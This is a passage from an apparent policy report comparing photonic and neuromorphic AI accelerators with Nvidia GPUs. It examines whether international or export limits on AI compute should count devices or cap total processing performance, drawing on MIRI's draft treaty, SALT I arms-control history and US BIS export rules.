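Some photonic designs are also unsuited to certain kinds of matrix multiplication. In attention, which a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, both matrices depend on the text, so the chip cannot load one of them in advance. Zhu and colleagues excluded interferometer meshes, a widely studied kind of photonic chip, from their attention test because these chips could not do the task. Setting such a mesh requires a separate calculation for each new matrix. For a matrix of only 12 by 12, that can take 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, in which time a 5-gigahertz optical core could take in 7.5 million sets of inputs.

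### Rewriting the weights

A device that handles fixed weights quickly, as in inference, may be slow at training. Training changes the weights at every step, and the chip also has to multiply activations by error signals to get the gradients. Both of these inputs are new each time, as in attention.

According to Jahannia and colleagues, weights that a chip sets by heating a component take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle. An array that accepts new inputs every nanosecond could process 1,000 to 10,000 sets of inputs in that time. To spend no more than a tenth of its time waiting, it would have to process at least 9,000 to 90,000 sets with each group of weights before changing them.

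Weights stored in phase-change materials, which switch between two solid forms, take 10 to 100 nanoseconds to write but wear out after 1 million to 100 million writes. A chip that rewrote them every 10 microseconds would reach 100 million writes in about 17 minutes. Electronic analog chips that store weights in similar materials have the same problem.

Even inference requires rewriting the weights when the model is larger than the array. Lightmatter's processor holds 65,536 weights in its optical cores at a time. One pass through BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 with about 108 million parameters, would require filling the cores about 1,650 times. Unless the array can hold the whole model, the makers' distinction between inference and training chips depends on how often the weights change and how much computation the chip does with each set of weights.

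Some photonic chips are designed to avoid slow weight updates. Zhu and colleagues describe designs that use fast modulators for both inputs and weights, and a thin-film lithium niobate chip that can update its weights at more than 40 gigahertz. Lightmatter sets its weights electrically. A regulator who hears that photonic chips cannot train because their weights are slow should ask which kind of chip is meant.

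### What engineers have measured

Lightmatter and Lightelligence both published papers on working processors in *Nature* in April 2025. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes Lightmatter's processor as a package of six chips with four 128-by-128 optical cores. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light.

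Lightmatter's processor has four cores of 128 by 128, which perform 65,536 multiply-accumulates (MACs) per cycle, or 65.5 trillion per second at 1 gigahertz. The H100's figure of 989 trillion per second is probably not a count of the same thing, because Nvidia counts a multiplication and an addition separately. Counted Nvidia's way, Lightmatter's processor would reach 131 trillion, between a seventh and an eighth of an H100, rather than the fifteenth that the unadjusted figures give. The H100 draws about 700 watts, so the two would use similar energy per operation.

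The 16-bit figure also needs careful interpretation, because Lightmatter uses adaptive block floating-point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one scale factor so that the converters can work with fewer bits. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that with this format the processor kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital hardware on a standard image-classification test, without retraining the network. The processor also ran BERT and a program that plays Atari games. This is good evidence that photonic hardware can run ordinary models accurately, and Lightmatter says no photonic chip had done so before.

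Lightmatter's team thinks the architecture could grow to 512 by 512 units on one die. At the same clock rate, it would do about 524 trillion operations per second, slightly more than half the rate of an H100. For now, the company says the problem to solve is connecting millions of chips and that it is fully committed to doing so. Its photonics will therefore probably be used in AI clusters for links before they are used for arithmetic.

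Lightelligence's PACE has a single 64 by 64 core and an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, according to Liu and colleagues, who work for the company. Its inputs are only zeros and ones. PACE repeatedly sends its results back through the array until they settle, which suits optimisation problems such as finding the best way to divide a network in two. Each round takes about 3 nanoseconds, and Dumé reports that PACE solved one such problem 500 times as fast as the best GPU-based systems. Its throughput is about 1.4 trillion MACs per second (4,096 every 3 nanoseconds). The 500-fold advantage comes from the short delay between rounds, which would not speed up a training run because training depends on throughput.

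Q.ANT's second-generation processor is on sale, and the Leibniz and Jülich supercomputing centres in Germany have installed the company's servers. Q.ANT rates the processor at 8 billion operations per second and 150 watts. An H100 is more than 120,000 times as fast. The company argues that one of its optical elements can do a calculation, such as a square root, that would take hundreds or thousands of transistors. Even if every optical operation were worth a thousand ordinary ones, the processor would still have less than a hundredth of an H100's speed.

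Q.ANT also promises 30-fold energy savings, but these ratings do not support that figure for ordinary matrix multiplication. The first generation was slow, but the second multiplies matrices 50 times as fast and has run an image generator with 59 million parameters.

*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest laboratory figure, 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), for a chip with 256 by 256 optical units. The range is the product of 256, 100 channels and 20 to 128 billion symbols per second, with each multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. The accuracy was 6 bits.

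If the laboratory figure held up in a complete system, the chip would match the throughput of between half an H100 and three H100s running at 8 bits. But the team reached 7 bits only on 8 by 8 channels. At the reported 120 billion symbols per second, that gives about 15 trillion operations per second, a few hundred times less than the top of the headline range. The team tested the system with a 500-million-parameter language model, which generated accurate text.

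Other recent devices are for inference too. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted machine with nine inputs and three outputs, so it performs 27 multiplications at a time. Microsoft's analog optical computer is for both inference and combinatorial optimization (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, *Nature*, 2025).

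The British company Lumai has run larger models. Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026) reports that Lumai's optical server ran language models with billions of parameters fast enough for live use, which the company calls a first. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* advertises optical multiplication of matrices up to 2,048 by 2,048, at precision equivalent to 4 or 8 bits, for its next servers, which Lumai also describes as inference servers.

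| Device | Kind of figure | Array | Operations per second (trillions) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | Maker's rating | – | 989 (16-bit), 1,979 (8-bit) | 8 to 16 bits |
| Lightmatter processor | Measured | Four of 128 × 128 | 65.5, or 131 counted as Nvidia counts | 16-bit block format |
| Lightelligence PACE | Measured | 64 × 64 | About 2.7, from its cycle time | 7.61 bits, with one-bit inputs |
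| Q.ANT, second generation | Maker's rating | – | 0.008 | 16 bits |
| Zhou and colleagues | Laboratory result | 256 × 100 channels | 1,000 to 6,000 | 6 bits |
| Neurophos T100 | Plan | About 1,000 × 1,000 | 470,000 | 4 bits |

### The Tulkas T100

Neurophos's T100 is the device people are most likely to mention when they say that photonics will make existing limits obsolete. Neurophos, which has raised $110 million, says its optical modulators are about 10,000 times smaller than those made in ordinary photonic factories, so an array of roughly 1,000 by 1,000 fits on one chip. TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* reports a clock rate of 56 gigahertz, 768 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 1 to 2 kilowatts. Neurophos expects full production in mid-2028, with first shipments in the thousands. *Neurophos*, Harold's interview with the chief executive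 Patrick Bowen, reports that the company has demonstrated key parts of the optical core in silicon.

The published figures for Neurophos's chip are hard to reconcile. One array of 1,024 by 1,024 at 56 gigahertz gives 117 petaFLOPS, a quarter of the 470 the company claims, yet TechRadar reports that the chip needs only a single core. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* gives 2,000 petaFLOPS at 4 bits for a whole server, and company images show eight devices in the server, which would make 250 petaFLOPS each. TechRadar had earlier reported a planned chip with 234 petaOPS and a clock above 100 gigahertz. Revised designs or different ways of counting could explain these differences, but they are a reason to treat all the figures as targets.

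The most useful number for judging the T100 as a training device is its 16-bit speed. XPU.pub gives 1.6 petaFLOPS for the whole server, or 0.2 per device, about a fifth of one H100. The T100 is 1,250 times slower at 16 bits than at 4 bits. Splitting 16-bit numbers into 4-bit pieces would make it only 16 times slower, so the 16-bit figure probably describes the conventional digital circuits beside the optical core.

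At 8 bits, the same splitting would limit the T100 to 118 petaFLOPS, about sixty times an H100's 8-bit speed. One T100 might therefore do the training work of anywhere from a fraction of an H100 to several dozen H100s, depending on how accurately its optical core computes. The upper end assumes that memory, digital circuits and weight rewriting all keep up with the optical core.

Neurophos plans a narrower use for the first T100, which will handle prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt before answering. Bowen expects customers to install racks of T100s next to racks of GPUs. Prefill applies the same weights to many words, works well at low precision and needs few changes to the weights, so it avoids most of the obstacles described above.

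The T100's 768 gigabytes of memory are a real advantage, nearly ten times what an H100 has. Training commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, so one T100 could hold a model of 48 billion parameters. The two-trillion-parameter model from the previous section would need at least 42 T100s, however fast they were.

### GPUs keep getting faster too

A photonic device that arrives in 2028 will compete with that year's GPUs. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twenty times as many as the V100 from 2017, which is somewhat faster growth than Epoch AI's trend of 1.41-fold a year.

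GPU performance at low precision has risen even faster. XPU.pub credits a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs from the B200 generation with 720 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, or 10 per GPU, which would make a T100 47 times as fast as one of them. TechSpot puts the T100 at roughly ten times the speed of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, which implies about 47 petaFLOPS per Rubin GPU. If GPU speeds then grew only at Epoch AI's rate, a tenfold lead would shrink to about sixfold by mid-2028. Anyone drafting a rule around a fiftyfold jump from photonics should therefore check which GPU the comparison uses.

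16-bit comparisons need the same care. XPU.pub lists the same Nvidia rack at 360 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, or 5 per GPU. That figure appears to include the doubling for skipped zeros that inflates Nvidia's data sheets, so 2.5 is the better baseline for ordinary training. By that baseline, a T100 limited to its 16-bit circuits would run at less than a tenth of the speed of the Nvidia GPU, which came out four years earlier.

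### What remains unsolved

China has a particular reason to pursue photonic computing because US export controls restrict its access to advanced GPUs. In June 2026 it opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026), the laboratory will bring universities and companies together to work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Its director, the photonics professor Zou Weiwen, called the technology an important path to greater computing power, but said that researchers still have to overcome fundamental scientific challenges before it reaches its theoretical performance.

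Liu and colleagues, writing from the Chinese side of Lightelligence, name more specific problems: optical loss and noise, the share of manufactured chips that work, packaging, and keeping the hardware accurate over long periods. They add that AI software and training methods were developed around digital chips. Photonic accelerators don't need the most advanced factories, however. PACE's electronic control chip uses a 28-nanometre process, more than a decade old, and Lightmatter's uses 12 nanometres. If the problems were solved, export controls on the latest manufacturing equipment would hinder photonic accelerators less than they hinder GPUs.

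### Whether one has trained a large model

As of December 2026, no published result shows a photonic or analog device training a large model of the kind that cluster limits are meant to prevent. Reports of "trained" photonic networks can mislead because the training may have happened on ordinary computers, with engineers then copying the weights to the chip. Xiang and colleagues call this offline training and distinguish it from training on the photonic hardware itself. Q.ANT's software library, as the company lists it, covers only the forward pass, which is used in both training and inference.

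The closest thing to an exception is an experiment by Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), who trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters using electronic hardware and an optical processor together. *PNAS* has since published their paper, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, according to Nuit Blanche (2026), a blog on computing and signal processing.

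Direct feedback alignment replaces part of the usual gradient calculation. Normally the error at the end of the network travels backwards through every layer in turn. Direct feedback alignment instead multiplies the error by a fixed table of random numbers and sends the result to all the layers at once. The network gradually adjusts until this crude signal becomes useful. Random multiplication is easy to do with light. Tiny mirrors encode the error in a laser beam, the beam scatters through a cloudy material, and a camera records the resulting pattern. The material acts as the table of random numbers, which never needs rewriting.

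Wang and colleagues rate the optical processor at 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts, which is nominally one and a half times the speed of an H100. But training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for the same model by the conventional method. The processor reaches its rated speed only with about a million inputs and two million outputs, and the language model needed roughly a thousand of each.

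The optical signals went directly to 330 million of the model's parameters, and electronics did the rest. To save time, the team used a small collection of film dialogue and limited the model to 24 tokens at a time, instead of the usual thousand or so. The model's output lacked logical connections between lines. If the two-hour comparison ran on a single GPU no faster than an H100, it used at most 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring.

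The optical method did better where the tables were larger. On a climate-prediction task with 55,000 inputs, a model of 134 million parameters trained with optical signals was nearly as accurate as one trained conventionally. In a speed test on simpler networks, the optical method was faster than the conventional one only at the largest size the GPU's memory could hold, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example against 13.39.

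## Limiting the number of devices

A limit on the number of devices does not require rating the speed of new hardware. Nobody knows how fast a T100 or any other photonic accelerator would be at training, but an inspector can walk through a data centre and count the accelerators without a data sheet, an agreed numerical precision or an estimate of utilisation.

Counting also suits the way companies make and sell AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few firms dominate the supply chain, with Nvidia leading in design and TSMC in manufacturing. As of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end data-centre AI chip. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, so most sales leave records.

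### How inspectors would count

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues mainly caps each cluster's throughput, but it also contains a detailed procedure for counting AI chips. Owners would first declare their clusters to their national authorities. Within 120 days, each country would give an international body a register of the chips in those clusters, listing their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice, so that inspectors could watch.

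Inspectors would then visit the sites, and authorities would compare the register with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Suppose the records show that a company bought 10,000 devices. Its register lists 9,400, it has certificates for 350 that it destroyed, and the authorities approved the transfer of another 150. That leaves 100 unexplained. If they are H100s, they would be enough for six clusters at MIRI's limit.

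Inspectors do not have to check every device. If 1% of the entries in a register are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. But this only reveals registered devices that are missing from the building. To find unregistered devices, inspectors have to pick machines in the building and look up their serial numbers in the register. They also have to search for undeclared buildings.

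Smuggling is probably the largest source of error. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than three times the 29,300 needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, and the wide range shows how hard these chips are to count.

An owner could also write off broken devices and repair them later, so the draft treats them as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It bans salvaging parts without permission and forbids owners from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Inspecting several sites on the same day would make such rotation harder.

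Small clusters are the hardest to count. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for finding clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful at 16. They don't schedule the registration of 16-H100-equivalent clusters until the second year, although the treaty text requires a complete register within 120 days. They also decided against registering every chip sold singly, because they expect few to be unaccounted for once the clusters are registered.

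### When the count is right and the limit still fails

A device cap can fail even if every number in the register is correct. If an owner replaces 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B200s, the cluster still complies with the cap, but its 16-bit throughput rises about two and a half times. With devices a hundred times as fast as an H100, the same cap would permit dozens of the runs it was meant to prevent. Regulators may not notice that the limit has become looser, because owners don't have to apply for permission or hide anything.

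The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear missiles. In 1972 they signed an interim agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, that limited missile launchers (silos and submarine launch tubes), which were easy to count. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), the two countries verified compliance by satellite, without on-site inspectors.

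According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 missile silos and have up to 710 submarine missile tubes under the agreement, and the Soviet Union could have 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. The agreement did not limit warheads.

Engineers could by then put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology called MIRV. According to the Naval Submarine League, the American Minuteman III, deployed from 1970, carried three warheads, and the Poseidon submarine missile, deployed from 1971, could carry ten. The table uses figures that Norris and Cochran compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*.

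| End of year | US missile launchers | Warheads on those missiles | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 4.1 |

The United States stayed within its launcher limit but increased its missile warheads by 73% in five years. The Soviet Union followed, deploying its first MIRV missile in 1974. By Norris and Cochran's count, its land-based launchers fell from 1,547 in 1972 to 1,398 in 1979, while the warheads on them rose from 1,547 to 4,186. The Soviet figures are less certain, because Norris and Cochran assumed each missile carried its maximum load. But Podvig (2008), using Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, also found more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles by 1978–79.

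The negotiators had tried to stop each launcher from becoming more powerful. The agreement prohibited both sides from significantly enlarging their silos, but missiles with several warheads fitted into the existing ones.

Later treaties limited what each missile carried. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, capped launchers and heavy bombers together at 2,400, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also limits the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile and forbids any new land-based missile with a greater throw-weight (roughly the payload a missile can deliver) than the heaviest one already deployed. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads.

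A cap on an AI cluster's total throughput is like a limit on warheads in arms control, and a maximum speed for each device is like a limit on warheads per missile.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because a device cap can loosen without anybody planning it. Data-centre owners routinely replace old hardware with faster models. With SALT I, American officials knew that the agreement left out warheads, and some wanted it that way. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger counted on MIRVs to keep the United States ahead. Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons systems unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

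Satellites cannot count accelerators inside a building as they could count missile silos. They can detect the building's heat, but heat was a fair guide to the number of devices only while nearly all devices were similar GPUs.

Moving from launchers to warheads also made counting harder. According to Kieninger, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig put the number of American missile warheads at about 5,900 in June 1972, while Norris and Cochran's table lists 4,028. Haig may have included warheads that the military had not yet deployed.

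Quality was even harder to measure. Podvig found that American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but overestimated their accuracy. It estimated that the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, while Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 metres. Regulators can measure AI hardware more easily, because they can buy a commercial device and test it. When they cannot yet do this, as with the T100, a rule based on speed depends on estimates that may be just as far off.

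### What counts as one device

A factory makes dies, which are small rectangles of silicon. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a package, usually with memory, then puts packages on a board and boards in a server. Any of these could count as one device. An H100 is a package with one processor die, while a B200 has two, which software treats as one GPU.

Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs. In 2025 it called a planned rack of 72 Rubin GPU packages NVL144, counting its 144 dies. In 2026 it went back to counting packages and called the rack NVL72.

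The next table shows how much the choice matters. It lists the hardware that a cap of ten devices would allow with Nvidia GPUs of the B200 generation.

| What the rule means by "device" | GPU packages allowed | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 5 | 13 |
| Package | 10 | 25 |
| Board with eight packages | 80 | 202 |
| Rack with 72 packages, treated as one server | 720 | 1,820 |

A rack could plausibly count as one device. Scher and colleagues call the 72-GPU system a "server", the same word they use for a machine with eight H100s. Under a cap on servers, an owner could therefore replace eight-GPU machines with 72-GPU systems and have nine times as many GPUs without exceeding it.

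The package is the most practical unit to count. Makers usually sell, label and rate accelerators by the package, and an owner can't easily take one apart and still use it. But packages can be very different sizes. Cerebras sells a processor made from nearly a whole silicon wafer, with more than fifty times the area of an H100's processor die.

Photonic hardware fits these categories less neatly. Lightmatter's processor combines six chips in one package, so it counts as one device or six, depending on the rule. The optical processor that Wang and colleagues used for training multiplies in a piece of cloudy material instead of a chip, so it is unclear what a rule that counts dies or packages would count. A drafter could avoid this by defining a device as the smallest complete unit that can run a calculation, whatever its parts are.

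### Which hardware the definition covers

A count also depends on which kinds of hardware it includes. SALT I did not cover bombers, which carried almost half of US strategic warheads in 1972 (3,845 of the 7,873 that Norris and Cochran list).

The MIRI draft's definition requires a 28-nanometre process or finer, and whether a photonic accelerator meets it may depend on which part an inspector examines. The control electronics in Lightelligence's PACE and in Lightmatter's processor both qualify, even if the photonic chips beside them would not. A device with older control electronics might fall outside the definition.

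In their notes, Scher and colleagues use capacity as the test instead, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other chips. That would cover a fast photonic cluster, but an owner trying to avoid monitoring could point to the definition in the treaty text. The drafters could fix this by moving the capacity test into the definition and dropping the process size, or by making the process size only one of several ways to qualify.

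The October 2023 wording of the American export control on AI chips, entry 3A090, leaves room for argument about a chip that does most of its arithmetic with light. It covers integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units" above certain performance levels, and its main threshold was a total processing performance of 4,800. The planned T100 would score about 3,200 if only its digital circuits counted, and about 1.9 million if its 4-bit optical core counted too. A separate test based on chip area might still cover the device at the lower score. BIS has since amended the entry, so anyone borrowing the wording would need to check the current text.

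A limit that counts only data-centre products would miss gaming GPUs used for AI training. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them for this purpose, in breach of the company's terms of service. Gaming GPUs can be cheaper than data-centre models, and some fall outside export controls.

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue more broadly, in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, that export controls and risk tiers based on compute "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips", which have brain-inspired designs. Many of these chips compute only when a signal, called a spike, arrives, so the number of operations depends on the data. Designers often report spikes or "synaptic operations" instead of FLOP.

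Their main example is IBM's NorthPole. Sixteen NorthPole cards, drawing 672 watts in total, ran a language model with 3 billion parameters and produced 28,356 tokens per second. One H100, at 700 watts, produced 406. The sixteen cards together were 70 times as fast as the H100, but each card was only about four times as fast, so the result depends on what counts as one device. The comparison also favours NorthPole because the H100 handled one request at a time while the NorthPole cards handled 28, and GPUs produce many more tokens per second when they process many requests together.

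Regulators could still measure NorthPole in operations in this example. The model was an ordinary language model, which needs about two operations per parameter for each token. Producing 28,356 tokens per second therefore takes roughly 170 trillion low-precision operations per second, and a throughput cap could use that number. The argument against counting operations is stronger for chips that actually compute with spikes, such as Intel's Loihi 2, but the Loihi 2 result that Kashif and colleagues give comes from MNIST, a small test in recognising handwritten digits and a far smaller task than training a large language model.

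A device cap is easier to apply to neuromorphic chips, because an inspector can count them without deciding how many FLOP a spike is worth. But a device count can also overstate how dangerous a cluster is. Each NorthPole card has 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, so at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, holding a two-trillion-parameter model for training would take about 167,000 cards. A cap that treated each card as equal to an H100 would restrict clusters that could not realistically train such a model.

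### How owners could get around a count

The easiest response to a device cap is to buy fewer, larger devices. Owners already have reason to do this, since larger packages keep more data inside and need fewer cables, and a cap would give makers another reason to build them. SALT II addressed the equivalent problem by limiting the number of warheads on each type of missile. For AI hardware, a drafter could set a maximum device size and count any larger package as two or more devices.

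If the maximum were set in operations per second, the regulator would again be relying on the data sheet. Silicon area and memory are easier to check, but neither is a reliable guide to speed, particularly for photonic chips, whose optical parts are often much larger than transistors. A limit based on area would still have caught the move from one die to two.

Owners could also move work to parts that the rule does not count. Some network switches already add up gradients in transit, so the accelerators don't have to. If makers built more arithmetic into switches, memory or optical links, a count of accelerators would leave out more of the cluster's computing. The register in the MIRI draft lists interconnects as well as chips, so inspectors would at least know about these parts. A stricter rule would count any component that can do more than a set fraction of an H100's work, whatever its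 maker calls it.

A third possibility is to use hardware that the definition leaves out, such as gaming GPUs or photonic chips made on older processes. Drafters can reduce this risk if they define devices by what they can do and let the regulator add new kinds. They could also count an unlisted accelerator as, say, a hundred devices until its maker has shown how fast it is. The maker would then have a reason to provide evidence quickly, although a high default count could also keep harmless new products off the market while the regulator tests them.

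Each of these fixes requires someone to judge how much computing a piece of hardware can do, which a simple count was supposed to avoid. The more of them a rule includes, the closer it comes to a cap on total throughput.

### Where a device count is still useful

A count works well when the rule names the hardware. A licence for up to 10,000 H100s also limits throughput, because 10,000 H100s cannot exceed about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. Inspectors can enforce it by reading labels and checking serial numbers. An American draft rule of this kind would have given quick approval to shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 GPUs, a single model that BIS already knew how to rate.

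Counting devices also helps inspectors check a limit stated in other units. Suppose an owner declares a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors find 2,000 devices. Each device would have to equal five H100s. If the serial numbers belong to a model rated at ten, the cluster has twice the declared throughput. If the model is rated at two, the declared total would require 5,000 devices, and the inspectors should ask where the other 3,000 are.

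This check also works for photonic hardware, but only after someone has rated its performance. If the owner of 10,000 H100s asks to replace them with a new photonic model, the regulator can count the new devices as easily as the old ones, but it still has to decide how many H100s each new device is equivalent to.

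## Limiting total throughput

A regulator that has decided how many H100s each new device is worth can cap a cluster's total speed instead of its number of devices. Inspectors still count the hardware, but they multiply the count of each type of device by its rating. Replacing 10,000 H100s with 2,000 devices that are each five times as fast then leaves the cluster's total unchanged. How well this works depends on the ratings.

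### Total processing performance

American export rules rate AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter calculates the TPP of each and adds them up. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, which counts as 989 trillion operations, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824.

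Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824, the TPP of an H100, converts it into H100-equivalents. A B200 does about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 40,000 and it counts as about 2.5 H100s. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, even though its memory is larger and faster.

In the MIRI treaty draft, Scher and colleagues give 15,824 both as the TPP of one H100 and as the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. The figures match only because one H100's speed, 989 trillion operations per second, is multiplied by 16 bits in the first case and by 16 devices in the second. The TPP of 16 H100s is 253,184, so a drafter who copied 15,824 into a limit written in TPP would allow one H100 instead of sixteen.

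The definition also settles some arguments about advertised speeds. It counts only calculations on dense matrices, so it excludes the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises for skipping zeros. At 16 bits, Lightmatter's photonic processor would have a TPP of about 2,100, or 13% of an H100's. But the definition uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, and Lightmatter's number format lets its converters work with fewer than 16 bits. If a regulator decided that 8 bits was the right length, the TPP would halve.

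### Which precision counts

Most accelerators can work at several precisions, and the American rule requires exporters to use whichever gives the highest TPP. For GPUs the choice hardly matters, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 at 16 bits and 15,832 at 8 bits, and a B200 has 40,000 at either 16 or 4 bits.

Photonic accelerators don't follow this pattern. XPU.pub describes a planned server of eight T100s, rated at 2,000 petaFLOPS in 4-bit precision and 1.6 petaFLOPS in 16-bit. Its TPP is 8 million at 4 bits, equal to 506 H100s, and 25,600 at 16 bits, equal to 1.6 H100s.

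If the optical hardware did 16-bit work in 4-bit pieces, the server would reach 125 petaFLOPS, or 126 H100-equivalents, which is between the other two answers. TPP understates the work this takes, because it counts a 16-bit operation as four 4-bit operations, but splitting one takes sixteen.

The highest TPP may be fair for processing prompts, but the lowest is closer for training that needs 16-bit arithmetic throughout. A limit meant to prevent training therefore overcounts this server if based on the highest TPP, and may badly undercount it if based on the 16-bit TPP. Overcounting is safer for a regulator, but it could keep a customer from buying a machine that Neurophos designed for inference.

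Low precision also lets a cluster within the limit reach the banned level of training compute sooner, because the MIRI draft weights a cluster's speed by bit length but not the FLOP in a training run. A cluster at the limit would need two years with 8-bit numbers but only one year with 4-bit numbers. Developers cannot yet train large models well with only 4-bit arithmetic. If they learn to, a rule like MIRI's will delay a banned run for only half as long as MIRI calculated.

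### Rules that use this unit

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second and did not specify a bit length. About 101,000 H100s reach that threshold at 16 bits, but half as many reach it at 8 bits. Similarly, 20,000 B200s would have reached half the threshold in 16-bit operations and twice the threshold in 4-bit operations. The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, but it ended before the department had finished.

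The order did not specify a bit length, which would have mattered far more for photonic hardware. At 4 bits, it would take 213 T100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at their planned speed of 470 petaFLOPS, or 400 at the 250 petaFLOPS per device that the server figure implies. If the order meant 16-bit operations, it would take 500,000.

The AI Diffusion Rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which includes the bit length. BIS required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and officials would consider the amount of computing power among other factors. Most countries outside a group of close allies would have had a total allocation, which news reports put at about 50,000 GPUs, or about 790 million TPP if they were H100s. A country that bought B200s would have used up its allocation after about 20,000. A cap in TPP therefore allows fewer devices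 as buyers move to faster chips, whereas a cap of 50,000 devices would have let a country buying B200s get two and a half times as much computing power.

But the rule set limits per country, so a country could have put its whole allocation in one building. Fifty thousand H100s are more than the 29,300 needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* also argues that the rule was unlikely to reduce total shipments much, because companies could build in countries without a cap, or American cloud companies could run the chips abroad.

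Parts of the rule remained in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still required exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in an application and to apply separately for each country with an allocation. The interim rule of November 2026 removes most of what was left.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) began allowing officials to consider applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Exporters must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale.

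Writing the comparison in TPP makes no difference because it covers only one product. Every H200 has the same TPP, so half the total TPP is half the chips. The choice between TPP and chip count would matter only if the rule set one total for all products together.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, estimates that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers, so the cap would let China buy up to 850,000. AMD's chips bring the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. CNAS expects the cap to grow very little, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

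The January rule does not limit cluster size either. The 850,000 H200s are as fast at arithmetic as 850,000 H100s, enough for 29 of those 100-day runs at once. CNAS argues that once the chips are in China, a buyer could easily pass them to somebody else, and that the US government can change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time.

The rule also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). A photonic accelerator that went on sale later would not qualify, whatever its rating.

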